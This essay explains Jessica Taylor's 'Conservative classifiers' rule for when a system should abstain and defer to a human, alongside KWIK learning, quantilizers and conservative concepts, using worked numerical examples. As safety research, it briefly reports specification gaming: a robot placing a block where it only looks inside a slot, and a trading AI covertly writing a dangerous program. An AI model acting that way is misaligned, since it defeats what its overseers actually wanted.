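# Jessica Taylor's "Conservative Classifiers" and the problem of inductive ambiguity

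## What inductive ambiguity is and how a learner could notice it

Jessica Taylor wrote "Conservative classifiers", a short mathematical post, in 2016, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The post derives a rule for when a system should act on a classifier's answer and when it should abstain, for example by handing the question to a human. Taylor published it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of its research problems (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015).

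The post is part of a wider research programme. By the summer of 2016, MIRI was planning to split its research time between an older, more abstract agenda and a new one, led by Taylor, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning (MIRI 2016). In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out eight open problems for the new agenda. They wanted guarantees that would look extreme in ordinary engineering, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. The first problem is inductive ambiguity identification, which means training a system to notice and report when its training data do not settle how it should classify something new.

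### Training data and what comes after

To build a cat classifier, programmers collect photographs instead of writing down what a cat looks like. People label the photographs "cat" or "not cat", and a learning algorithm adjusts a formula with many free parameters until its outputs match the labels. These photographs are the training data, and whatever the finished classifier labels afterwards is test data. Some kinds of photograph are common in training and others are rare. The training distribution describes how likely each input was to appear in training.

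Guarantees of accuracy usually depend on the assumption that each new input is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. This is called the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed. It matters because an error rate is an average that depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of daytime photographs and 50% of night photographs, and night photographs made up 1% of the training data. Its overall error rate on that mix is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%. If the same classifier is used in a security camera that takes 40% of its pictures at night, the rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50%, or 20.6%. This kind of change in the mix of inputs is called distribution shift.

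Inductive ambiguity arises when several plausible rules all fit the training data but disagree about a new case, so the data don't determine the correct label. This differs from the example above, where the correct labels were never in doubt and the classifier was just bad at night photographs. Taylor gave an example of inductive ambiguity in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A person knows that wild cats are cats, but a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs may have no way to work that out, because "house cat" and "member of the cat family" describe the same training pictures.

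### The parable of the tanks

The agenda illustrates inductive ambiguity with an older story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and that the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness.

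Two rules fit such a training set perfectly, and they come apart only on kinds of photograph that the set does not contain:

| Photograph | In the training data? | Label if tank type matters | Label if brightness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | Yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloud | Yes | American | American |
| American tank, sun | No | American | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloud | No | Soviet | American |

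No number of additional photographs of the first two kinds would help, because both rules label all of them correctly. The standard check, testing the classifier on data held back from training, would not help either, because those pictures come from the same two kinds. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can recognise the gap in the last two rows and ask its user about it, but only when it needs to.

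They are right to call the story a parable, since no primary source has been found for any version of it. Their source is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman quotes the passage in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The Dreyfuses introduce the story as a "legend" and cite nothing, and their version is about woods with and without hidden tanks, not Soviet and American tanks. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, which differ in the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the feature that fooled the network. Branwen traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Their 1964 paper doesn't mention such a failure, and their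 group was already interested in processing that removes absolute brightness from an image. Branwen concludes that the event probably never happened.

The failure it describes does happen, though. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues add an example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Either story can be used to define inductive ambiguity.

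### Which questions are worth asking

The problem came to the 2016 agenda from an earlier MIRI document, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which discusses systems that learn human values from labelled examples. A training set might mark many observations of happy people as good and many of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are valuable, and a powerful system following it might build cheap animatronic figures with smiles. Nobody thought to include a smiling machine labelled "worthless", so the data don't rule this out. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a system could find the dimensions that its training data neglect and query its operators about them. They called this "ambiguity identification". Taylor and colleagues credit them with the name and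 extend it to "inductive ambiguity identification".

Any finite set of examples neglects infinitely many dimensions, most of which do not matter. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a system that spends its first week asking the programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious which of these questions should come first, but Soares saw no reason to expect that the system would. He suggested studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact criterion for identifying the ambiguities that matter.

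Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, has a page called *Identifying ambiguous inductions*. A commenter there objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could infer what was going on by predicting what its users would say, so the hard part must be getting it to care. The reply was that the system may be using induction to learn what a "user" is and what a user wants, so it can't rely on a finished model of the user while it is still building one. In a partial concession, a second commenter suggested that early, easy inferences might guide later, harder ones. That seems to me to describe the hope correctly, but it leaves open how far anyone could trust the earliest inferences.

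Arbital also distinguishes inductive ambiguity from the similar problem of active learning, a long-established branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses examples for a human to label so that it can locate a concept's boundary quickly. A learner that has already settled on brightness might show its user grey images of intermediate brightness. The baffled user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the learner would end up with a precise threshold for the wrong concept. To notice the ambiguity, the learner has to recognize that the user could have had a different concept in mind.

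Taylor and colleagues compare their problem with "robustness to distributional change", a problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda of the same year led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain. The goal is for a system to behave well when test data differ from training data, either because realistic statistical assumptions let it generalise correctly or because it detects the novelty and does something cautious, such as asking a human. Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge the same and the framing only slightly different. But the chart in MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper* (2016), marks the two only as similar.

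Distributional shift causes harm through ambiguity only when it introduces cases on which the plausible rules disagree. If the army's classifier were shown only Soviet tanks in sunshine, the distribution would have shifted considerably, but no label would be in doubt.

### KWIK learning

Most classifiers give no warning in such cases. Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Bayesian classifiers can do better because they keep a probability distribution over their own parameters. One with a variable for how much light level matters would become uncertain about a sunlit American tank, but someone has to supply that variable. Another method, conformal prediction, outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one about, say, 95% of the time, which offers little assurance when a single error could be disastrous.

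KWIK learning, short for "Knows What It Knows", is the framework closest to what the agenda asks for. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it as a game. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, H, each a complete rule for labelling inputs. One of them, h*, is true, but the learner does not know which. Inputs then arrive one at a time. For each, the learner either gives an answer, which must be within a small distance ε of the truth, or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and is then shown a label. One inaccurate answer loses the game. The learner must keep the probability of losing below a chosen δ, and there must be a limit on how many times it outputs ⊥.

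When H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a very simple procedure wins:

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that no label has yet contradicted. At the start this is all of H.
2. When an input arrives, work out the label that each hypothesis on the list assigns to it.
3. If they all agree, give that label.
4. If any two disagree, output ⊥, obtain the true label from the human, and strike out every hypothesis that assigned a different one.

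The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so any answer that every hypothesis on the list gives must be correct. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, because at least two disagreed and at most one of those can have been right. Disagreement is impossible once only one hypothesis is left, so the learner can output ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses it began with.

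In the tank example, suppose H contains two hypotheses, "tank type" and "brightness". The first photograph shows a Soviet tank in sunshine. Both hypotheses label it "Soviet", so the learner does too. The second shows an American tank in sunshine. The type hypothesis labels it "American" and the brightness hypothesis labels it "Soviet", so the learner outputs ⊥. The human answers "American", which rules out the brightness hypothesis. From then on the learner labels every photograph by tank type, including photographs of Soviet tanks in cloudy weather, which it has never seen. It has asked one question, the maximum that the bound allows for two hypotheses.

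Li and colleagues give another example. A bar has n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible crowd might need to say it 1,024 times.

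The learner needs to ask more questions when the human's labels are noisy. If the labels behave like flips of a biased coin, and the learner must estimate the bias to within ε with at most a δ chance of failure, Li and colleagues' bound is (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) uses of ⊥. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 questions about the same input.

Accounts of KWIK differ on whether it needs i.i.d. data. Alex Turner's post *Open-Category Classification* says that it does, and counts this against it, while Taylor and colleagues say that it relaxes the assumption. The original paper bears out Taylor and colleagues. In the definition an adversary picks the inputs, in any order it likes, and Li and colleagues recommend the framework for cases where the learner's own behaviour affects what it meets next. This matters for the tanks. Once the Soviets learn that a classifier is in use they may start to disguise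 their tanks as American ones, and any guarantee that depended on a fixed distribution lapses. (The noisy bound does treat repeated labels as independent coin flips, but that is an assumption about the human's answers and places no restriction on the inputs.)

Taylor and colleagues name two main limits of KWIK learning. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few variables, and a learner that never guesses may need to ask for a great many labels. Suppose the rule has the form "the label is yes if features 3, 8 and 11 are all present", with n possible features. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that may guess and learn from its mistakes makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need to answer ⊥ a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With forty features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes,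 while the KWIK learner possibly asks on the order of a million questions.

Soares's worry about wind and elevation applies here too. A KWIK learner does not rank disagreements by importance and cannot choose its inputs, so it cannot arrange to ask about brains sooner. It may have to ask a question for every irrelevant hypothesis that fits the training data.

The second limit is realizability, the assumption that the true rule is in H. Suppose the army actually cares about who is driving the tank, which neither hypothesis covers. After its one query, the learner eliminates brightness and is left with tank type. Shown a captured Soviet tank with an American crew, it wrongly answers "Soviet". With only one hypothesis left, it can never output ⊥ again, so it gives no sign that it might be wrong. Li and colleagues listed the unrealizable case as an open problem. In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári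 proposed an "agnostic" version of KWIK that handles some of these cases, but Taylor and colleagues point out that even for linear rules, the number of labels it requires may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Easing one of the two limits also tends to worsen the other. The obvious way to make sure that H contains the truth is to make H bigger, but the hypotheses in a bigger H disagree more. In the extreme case, H contains every possible labelling of the inputs, so it certainly contains the truth, but the learner outputs ⊥ on every input it has not already seen.

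### A prior with a grain of truth

Taylor's own approach, as she described it in the talk, was to weaken the realizability assumption by restating the problem in terms of probabilities. The system has a prior, Q, which assigns a probability to each possible labelling f of all the inputs. Q is wrong in some way, and the system does not know the "true" prior, P. The aim is for the system to do almost as well, on average over P, as it would if it had known P from the start.

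With no connection between Q and P this is hopeless. Taylor therefore added what she called a grain of truth assumption: for some number m, and for every labelling f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / m.

Q must give every labelling at least 1/m of the probability that P gives it. If m is 10 and P gives a labelling a probability of one half, Q must give it at least one twentieth. Equivalently, for m greater than 1, Q is a mixture in which P has weight 1/m and some other distribution has the rest. One component of the system's beliefs is right, but the system does not know which.

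Finite realizability is a special case of the new assumption. If Q is spread evenly over the hypotheses in H and P puts all its probability on h*, the condition holds with m = |H|, which is 2 for the two tank hypotheses. The new assumption is weaker because P can be spread over many labellings and nobody has to write out a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

The assumption also lets the system bound the risk of an action. Summing the inequality over all the labellings on which the action would be a disaster shows that the true probability of disaster is at most m times the probability under Q. If the probability under Q is one in a thousand and m is 10, the true probability is at most one in a hundred. If m is 1,000, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. If Q gives zero probability to a labelling that has positive probability under P, no value of m satisfies the inequality.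 The designer still has to meet the realizability requirement, but through the choice of prior, which may be easier.

Taylor said the research was unfinished, but initial results suggested that a system could do fairly well under the assumption, and avoid catastrophic behaviour, in at least some settings. She named online supervised learning, in which inputs arrive one after another and the system learns from labels as it goes. The agenda had already stated that exact reasoning with a full distribution over the answers to every possible question would be intractable, so any practical system would also need good approximations, which had yet to be found.

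## Taylor's rule for when to use the classifier

Taylor published "Conservative classifiers" on 2 October 2015, though writers usually date it to 2016. The LessWrong archive page that opens with snarles's *Unbounded linear utility functions?* (2015) lists it under that day. The post also refers to Taylor's post on quantilizers, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates to 28 September 2015. In that earlier post, she said she was already writing up a solution for classifiers, which fits the October date. The reference lists of Alex Turner's *Ambiguity Detection* (2018) and his later *Open-Category Classification* give the year as 2016.

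So the rule is older than MIRI's machine learning agenda. In the agenda, Taylor and her colleagues cite her quantilizer paper but not this post, and they evidently did not propose the rule as their answer to inductive ambiguity.

Taylor's motivating example is an automated system for making moral judgments. Its designers collect people's verdicts on ordinary moral problems and train a classifier to reproduce them. With enough data, uniform convergence theorems guarantee that the classifier's expected performance on new examples from the same distribution will be close to its performance on the training examples. Later the system has to decide whether it would be good to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. This question is nothing like the training problems, so the theorems don't guarantee that the classifier will answer it well. Taylor wanted a system that would use the classifier for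 ordinary questions and abstain on this one.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation uses five quantities:

- p_train(x) is the training distribution, which the system knows.
- p_test(x) is the predicted test distribution, the system's own forecast of the next input.
- c(x) is the cost of acting on the classifier's answer to x. It is never negative and nobody knows it, but its average under p_train is at most 1.
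- k is the cost of abstaining, which is the same for every input.
- π(x) is the probability that the system uses the classifier if x comes up. The system chooses this.

The limit of 1 fixes the unit of cost. If k is 20, asking a human costs twenty times the most that the classifier can cost on an average training question. The expected cost of the next input is

Σ p_test(x) · [π(x)·c(x) + (1 − π(x))·k].

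The system cannot calculate this without knowing c. Taylor therefore has it choose the minimax policy, which has the lowest worst-case expected cost over all the cost functions that the training guarantee allows.

That guarantee limits only the average cost, so the cost of a rare input can be very high. An input that made up one in a hundred training questions could cost 100 each time if all the others cost nothing. In general, c(x) can be as high as 1/p_train(x). If all the cost falls on x, the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes is π(x)·p_test(x)/p_train(x). Spreading the cost over several inputs gives a weighted average of such terms, which can't exceed the largest, so the worst case is that all the cost falls on the input for which π(x)·p_test(x)/p_train(x) is largest.

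Suppose the system keeps that quantity at or below some cap d for every input. Each time it uses the classifier it saves the k that abstaining would have cost, so it should use the classifier as often as the cap permits:

π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}.

Taylor's rule uses the density ratio, p_test(x)/p_train(x), which measures how much more common the system predicts an input will be in use than it was in training. If the ratio is d or less, the system always uses the classifier. Above d, the chance of using it falls as the ratio rises, reaching zero for an input that had no chance of appearing in training.

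It remains to choose d. The worst-case expected cost is

k · (1 − Σ min{p_test(x), d · p_train(x)}) + d,

where the first term is the cost of abstaining and the second is the most that the classifier's mistakes can cost on average. Taylor's instruction is to pick the d that makes the total smallest. A simple test for this d follows from the formula. Raising d by a small amount ε adds ε to the second term. It also reduces the first term by kε times the combined training probability of all the inputs whose density ratio is above d. Raising d therefore pays as long as those inputs hold more than 1/k of the training probability, and the system should stop once they hold no more than that.

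The rule gives sensible results in two simple cases. If k is 1 or less, d is 0 and the system always abstains, because deferring to a human is no worse than using the classifier might be on average. If k is above 1 and the forecast matches the training distribution exactly, every density ratio is 1, so d is 1 and the system never abstains.

### A worked example

Suppose the moral questions come in three kinds, each treated as a single input: everyday disputes (A), business ethics (B) and proposals to remake the world (C). The penalty for abstaining is 20.

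| Input | p_train | p_test | Density ratio | Highest possible cost | Chance of using the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 100% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 | 11.1 | 100% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.32 | 32 | 100 | 6.25% |

Here 1/k is 0.05. While d is below 2, B and C both have ratios above d. Together they hold 0.10 of the training probability, which is more than 1/k, so raising d is worthwhile. Once d reaches 2, only C has a ratio above d, and it holds only 0.01, so d stays at 2. The system always uses the classifier on A and B, and uses it on C with probability 2 × 0.01/0.32, which is 6.25%.

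The system abstains on the remaining 30% of expected questions, at a cost of 20 × 0.30 = 6. Adding d gives a worst-case cost of 8. A system that never abstained would have a worst-case cost of 32, all of it on C. Always abstaining would have a cost of 20.

The system has a 6.25% chance of using the classifier on C, even though C is the kind of question that worried Taylor. If it used the classifier on A and B but always abstained on C, its worst-case cost would be 8.4 instead of 8. The training guarantee limits the total harm the classifier can do, so if it does as much as possible on B, it does none on C. The system can therefore sometimes use the classifier on C without making the worst case any worse, as long as the classifier could do no more harm there than on B. This reduces how often it has to ask the human.

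If the cost of abstaining rises to 200, 1/k is 0.005. C's share of the training probability, 0.01, exceeds this, so d rises to 32 and the system never abstains. This too makes sense under the assumptions, because the guarantee rules out any cost above 100 on C, so even the worst possible mistake would have a lower cost than abstaining.

### Planning for many inputs

A system that expects n questions could apply the rule to each one separately, but Taylor showed that it can do better by planning for all of them together. Let α(x) be the expected number of times that x will appear. Because expected costs add up, it matters only how often the system expects to use the classifier on x in total, and not when. The system can therefore fix one probability for each input in advance:

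β(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / α(x)}.

The value of d now minimises nk − k·Σ min{α(x), d·p_train(x)} + d, and the test involving 1/k is the same except that α(x) replaces p_test(x).

Suppose the training distribution is the same, k = 20, and the system knows that the first of ten questions will be C and the other nine will be A. If it decides question by question, it abstains on C, at a cost of 20, and uses the classifier on every A, at a worst-case cost of 1/0.90 each, or 10 for all nine. The total is 30. Under the joint rule, A's ratio is 9/0.90 = 10, C's is 1/0.01 = 100, and d is 10. The system still uses the classifier on every A, but now also uses it on C with probability 10%. Its worst-case cost is 10 for mistakes plus 0.9 × 20 = 18 for abstaining, or 28. As before, the saving arises because one cost function applies to all ten questions, and it cannot be at its worst on both A and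 C.

### The link with quantilizers

The step in which all the cost falls on a single input comes from Taylor's work on quantilizers. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks its possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. An agent that took the highest-ranked action could do great harm if its utility function left something out. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

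A quantilizer limits this harm because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the costs are. Drawing from the top 10% of actions multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes this as a limit on the agent's implicit loss, as distinct from the explicit utility it uses to rank actions.

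The converse also holds. If an agent took one action with more than 1/q times its base probability, and that action were the only costly one, the agent's expected cost would exceed the limit. For the limit to hold for every possible cost function, the agent must therefore cap the probability of each action separately. Taylor's classifier rule uses the same argument, with d in place of 1/q and π(x)·p_test(x) in place of the probability of an action.

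A quantilizer has to act and ranks some actions above others, so it gives the best ones as much probability as the cap permits. A system with a classifier does not choose its questions, and it saves the same k on each one it answers without asking the human. So on every input it uses the classifier with the highest probability the cap permits, and otherwise abstains.

The classifier has one advantage over a quantilizer, which is that its designers can at least estimate its average loss by testing it on labelled examples. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and MIRI warns in its summary of the paper of trouble where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Nobody has a labelled record of the hidden harms of ordinary human actions.

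### Novelty and ambiguity

Turner describes the rule as a way of rejecting examples from distributions too far from the training distribution. That is close, but the rule applies to individual inputs, and it rejects them for being more common in the forecast than in training. It takes no account of whether plausible hypotheses disagree about the answer, which is what makes a case ambiguous. The two tests can give opposite results:

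| Question | Density ratio | Do plausible rules disagree? | Taylor's rule | KWIK learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dispute, as common as in training | 1 | No | Uses the classifier | Answers |
| Everyday dispute, stamped with a later date | Infinite | No | Abstains | Answers |
| Smiley-face plan, expected in use but impossible in training | Infinite | Yes | Abstains | Asks |
| Freak dilemma, one in a million both in training and in the forecast | 1 | Yes | Uses the classifier | Asks |

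Taylor raised the problem in the second row herself. If every data point carries a timestamp, points that arrive after training have later timestamps than the training data, so each has a training probability of zero. The system will then abstain almost every time. She thought extra constraints on the classifier might prevent this.

A commenter on Taylor's quantilizer post had suggested considering only cost functions that an algorithm could efficiently learn, which would also help here. If the cost of a mistake cannot depend on the date, the system can ignore dates when it compares frequencies. But then someone has to decide which features the cost may depend on. This brings back Soares's difficulty of knowing which differences matter, as with wind patterns and elevation.

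Using the classifier on the freak dilemma in the last row is the more dangerous error. If the training set had 10,000 examples, there is only about a 1% chance that the dilemma appeared in it even once, so the labels almost certainly don't settle the answer. The training guarantee permits a cost of up to a million on this dilemma, but the system still uses the classifier because a one-in-a-million chance of that cost is an expected cost of only 1. That is correct if the aim is a low average cost, but Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that eventually make no significant mistakes at all.

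In exchange, the rule doesn't use a list of hypotheses, so it doesn't depend on the true one being listed. It works with any classifier known to have a low average loss on the training distribution. If the classifier has learned to detect brightness instead of tank type, the rule limits the expected harm even if nobody considered brightness.

The rule also treats an abstention only as a cost. Unlike in KWIK learning, the human's answer changes nothing in Taylor's formula. She suggested adding active learning, so that the system could ask the user about some inputs from a class it expects to see but has too little data to classify. In the worked example, the designers might collect enough labels on C to raise its share of the training data from 1% to 10%, which would lower A's share to 81%. If the retrained classifier still had an average cost of at most 1 on the new mix, the system would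 never abstain, and its worst-case cost would fall from 8 to 3.2.

### Forecasts and other assumptions

Taylor's rule depends on an accurate forecast of the questions the system will receive. Suppose the system in the example uses the training distribution as its forecast. It calculates a density ratio of 1 everywhere, so it never abstains, and it calculates a worst-case cost of 1. If C actually makes up 32% of the questions, the true worst-case cost is 32.

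The error also makes the system less cautious about unexpected inputs. The forecaster gave these inputs a low p_test(x), which lowers the density ratio and makes the system more likely to use the classifier. The system refers the smiley-face question to a human only if the forecast gave it a high probability, or if it was even less likely under the training distribution than under the forecast.

Taylor proposed making the system pessimistic about its forecasts as well. It might have many predictors, only one of which is guaranteed to be accurate, and choose the policy whose worst outcome across all their forecasts is best. Michael Cohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) later explored pessimism as a way to make systems cautious.

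However, too many predictors would make the system useless. If there were one predictor for every possible input, each assigning probability 1 to its own input coming next, the worst-case loss from using the classifier on x would be 1/p_train(x), compared with k for abstaining. The natural policy would then be to abstain on every input whose training probability is below 1/k, regardless of the forecast. This is reasonable for the three inputs in the example, where the system would abstain only on C. But any particular photograph or paragraph has a tiny training probability, so a system that classified photographs or paragraphs would abstain on nearly all of them.

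Taylor was also uneasy that the system has some chance of using the classifier on every input (except those with a training probability of exactly zero). She thought the adversarial assumptions justified this, but that it pointed to a flaw in the approach and that a principled fix might produce a better system. In the example, there is a 2% chance that the next question is C and the system uses the classifier on it, with a loss of up to 100. The formula treats this as equivalent to a certain loss of 2, but most people would not if the question were about remaking the world. Always abstaining on C raises the worst-case loss only to 8.4, which seems a small increase, but Taylor's derivation gives no principle for deciding which inputs to treat this way.

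The rule for many inputs assumes that the total cost is the sum of each decision's cost. Taylor's quantilizer post gives a case where this assumption fails badly. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. The AI could use its trades to write the code of a dangerous AI. Each choice had a 50% probability under the base distribution, so if the costs added up, the AI would seem at most twice as costly as one that traded at random. A moral classifier could fail similarly by giving verdicts that are each harmless but together permit something terrible.

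Another of Taylor's points suggests that the rule is sometimes too cautious, because it relies on a guarantee for one distribution although the same classifier may do well on many. Suppose that tests also show an average cost of at most 1 on an even mix of A and C. Then the cost of C is at most 2, not 100. Using the classifier on everything has a worst-case cost of 2.6, and the system no longer needs to abstain. So designers can make the rule more useful by testing the classifier on more kinds of data, without changing the classifier.

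Finally, Taylor's analysis does not cover cases where the system's policy affects its later inputs, as when the Soviets disguise their tanks. A forecast made before the classifier went into use would miss such changes, and an optimiser searching for inputs the classifier will approve could exploit the same gap much more thoroughly.

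## Conservative concepts and objects chosen by an optimiser

Taylor's rule is for a system that receives questions from outside. A system can also use a classifier as a goal, by making an object that the classifier will accept. MIRI's machine learning agenda treats this as a separate problem, called conservative concepts. These are learned categories that leave out odd edge cases but still admit new ordinary examples.

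### Neither the simplest category nor the smallest

The example in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* is a guessing game. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four categories fit:

| Category | How many numbers from 1 to 100 it admits | New members |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 46, including 1 and 99 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
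| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest category, but it admits −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. The list of four is the smallest and admits nothing new. A conservative boundary has to be relatively simple and admit as few things as possible, which favours the two categories in the middle. The definition does not specify how much simplicity to give up for a smaller category. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that the primes were simpler than the list, since defining a prime is hardly worthwhile for so few numbers.

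The same Arbital pages describe the "burrito problem", in which an AI must make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing, for example, five burritos and five other things. If none of the ten is poisonous, the simplest category that fits them need not exclude poison. The programmers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it "not a burrito", but the system might then use ricin, and after a ricin example it might use radioactive iodine. The hope is that a narrow category would exclude all of these because the five good burritos contained nothing like them. The category must still be broad enough to include a new burrito that isn't molecularly identical to any of the five.

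Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. They want a fairly average screwdriver. The simplest category that fits the scans may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The smallest category that fits contains only the 10,000 screwdrivers the system was shown. It can't copy any of those to the precision of the scan, so nothing it could make would count as a screwdriver.

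### What changes when the system makes the object

Suppose a screwdriver classifier wrongly accepts one in a million designs. If a system receives a single random design, the chance of a wrong acceptance is one in a million. If it searches through ten million designs, it will find about ten that the classifier wrongly accepts. If one of those is cheaper than every real screwdriver, a system that minimises cost will choose it. A low average error rate therefore doesn't protect a system that searches for the cheapest design the classifier accepts.

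Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why such searches produce strange results. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A commenter on Arbital reported a real case, heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to bring about what it recognised. The robot placed the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Adding information about the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. Because a poisoned burrito can likewise look exactly like a safe one, Arbital's version of conservatism applies to burritos themselves and not to pictures of them.

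Taylor and colleagues find three standard methods insufficient. The first is to train an ordinary classifier and make whatever it accepts with the most confidence. This works only if the negative examples represent what the system will meet later, and searching for the object with the highest confidence leads to edge cases that they represent badly. The second is to add such cases to the training data, but people may find weird objects hard to label, and the neural networks of the time still had further adversarial examples after this training. The third is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from human behaviour. It has a similar problem, because by default it also learns a simple separation between good and bad and then pushes towards edge cases.

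Unlike the first two methods, which admit too much, generative adversarial training may admit nothing. One system makes objects, while a critic tries to tell them from the real examples. For complex objects, the critic may be far better at detecting differences than the maker is at avoiding them. If the maker has none of the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the critic can reject everything it produces, including good screwdrivers.

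### Unambiguously positive instances

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a solution to inductive ambiguity identification could help here. The conservative concept could be the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. In terms of KWIK learning, an object would qualify if every hypothesis that fits the data classifies it as positive. This suits a system that makes objects, because it can skip designs on which the hypotheses disagree and choose one that they all classify as positive, whereas a KWIK learner has to ask about each input on which they disagree.

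How well this works depends on which hypotheses count as plausible. If all four number categories do, the only numbers they all accept are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the system can make nothing new. If the list of four is too contrived to count, the remaining hypotheses all accept the seven primes from 3 to 19. If the primes are too contrived as well, the accepted numbers are the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19. The opposite danger is that the plausible hypotheses don't include the correct one, which is the realizability problem again. If no hypothesis takes account of poison, they will all classify a poisoned burrito as a burrito.

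A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems proposed a similar method, keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the object most likely to be one. In the reply's example, the good burritos in the training data were fresh and the rejected ones stale. A system maximising the probability might keep increasing freshness far beyond that of any burrito it had seen. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this, but nobody can be sure the system would consider it.

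Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a class unified by more than people's intuitions about particular cases. The number game gives some reason for this doubt, because the data and the two requirements leave at least two reasonable answers, and we can choose between them only by making a further judgment about simplicity.

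According to Arbital, even a good conservative concept may contain a few dangerous instances that strong optimisation could find. One response is to make the planning conservative too, so that the system buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building a burrito with nanomachines, or at least shows the user any unusual step first. Another is to treat an object as exceptional if it is the only conservative instance with the special property the optimiser was searching for. This raises a puzzle about self-reference, because every object the system plans to make has the special property of having been planned.

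### Taylor's rule for a chosen object

The rule in *Conservative classifiers* can handle a simple version of the screwdriver problem. Suppose the system has settled on one design, x, and must decide whether to trust the classifier's approval or ask a human. The next input is certain to be x, so p_test(x) is 1 and no other input matters. By the 1/k test, the system always uses the classifier if p_train(x) is above 1/k and always abstains if it is below.

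With k = 20, the design would need a training probability of at least 5%, far higher than that of any detailed scan. Even if a scan recorded only 100 independent yes-or-no details, each with a 50% chance of being yes, any particular scan would have a probability of 1 in 2^100. The penalty for abstaining would have to be about 10^30 before the system accepted any design. With a smaller penalty, it refers both the average screwdriver and the tiny one to a human.

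The designers can avoid this by grouping similar objects. Suppose they sort the scans by length, and screwdrivers between 10 and 30 centimetres make up 45% of the training objects. If they treat this group as one input, it passes the 5% test, with a worst-case cost of 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Tiny screwdrivers never appeared in training, so the system abstains on them, as Taylor and colleagues would want.

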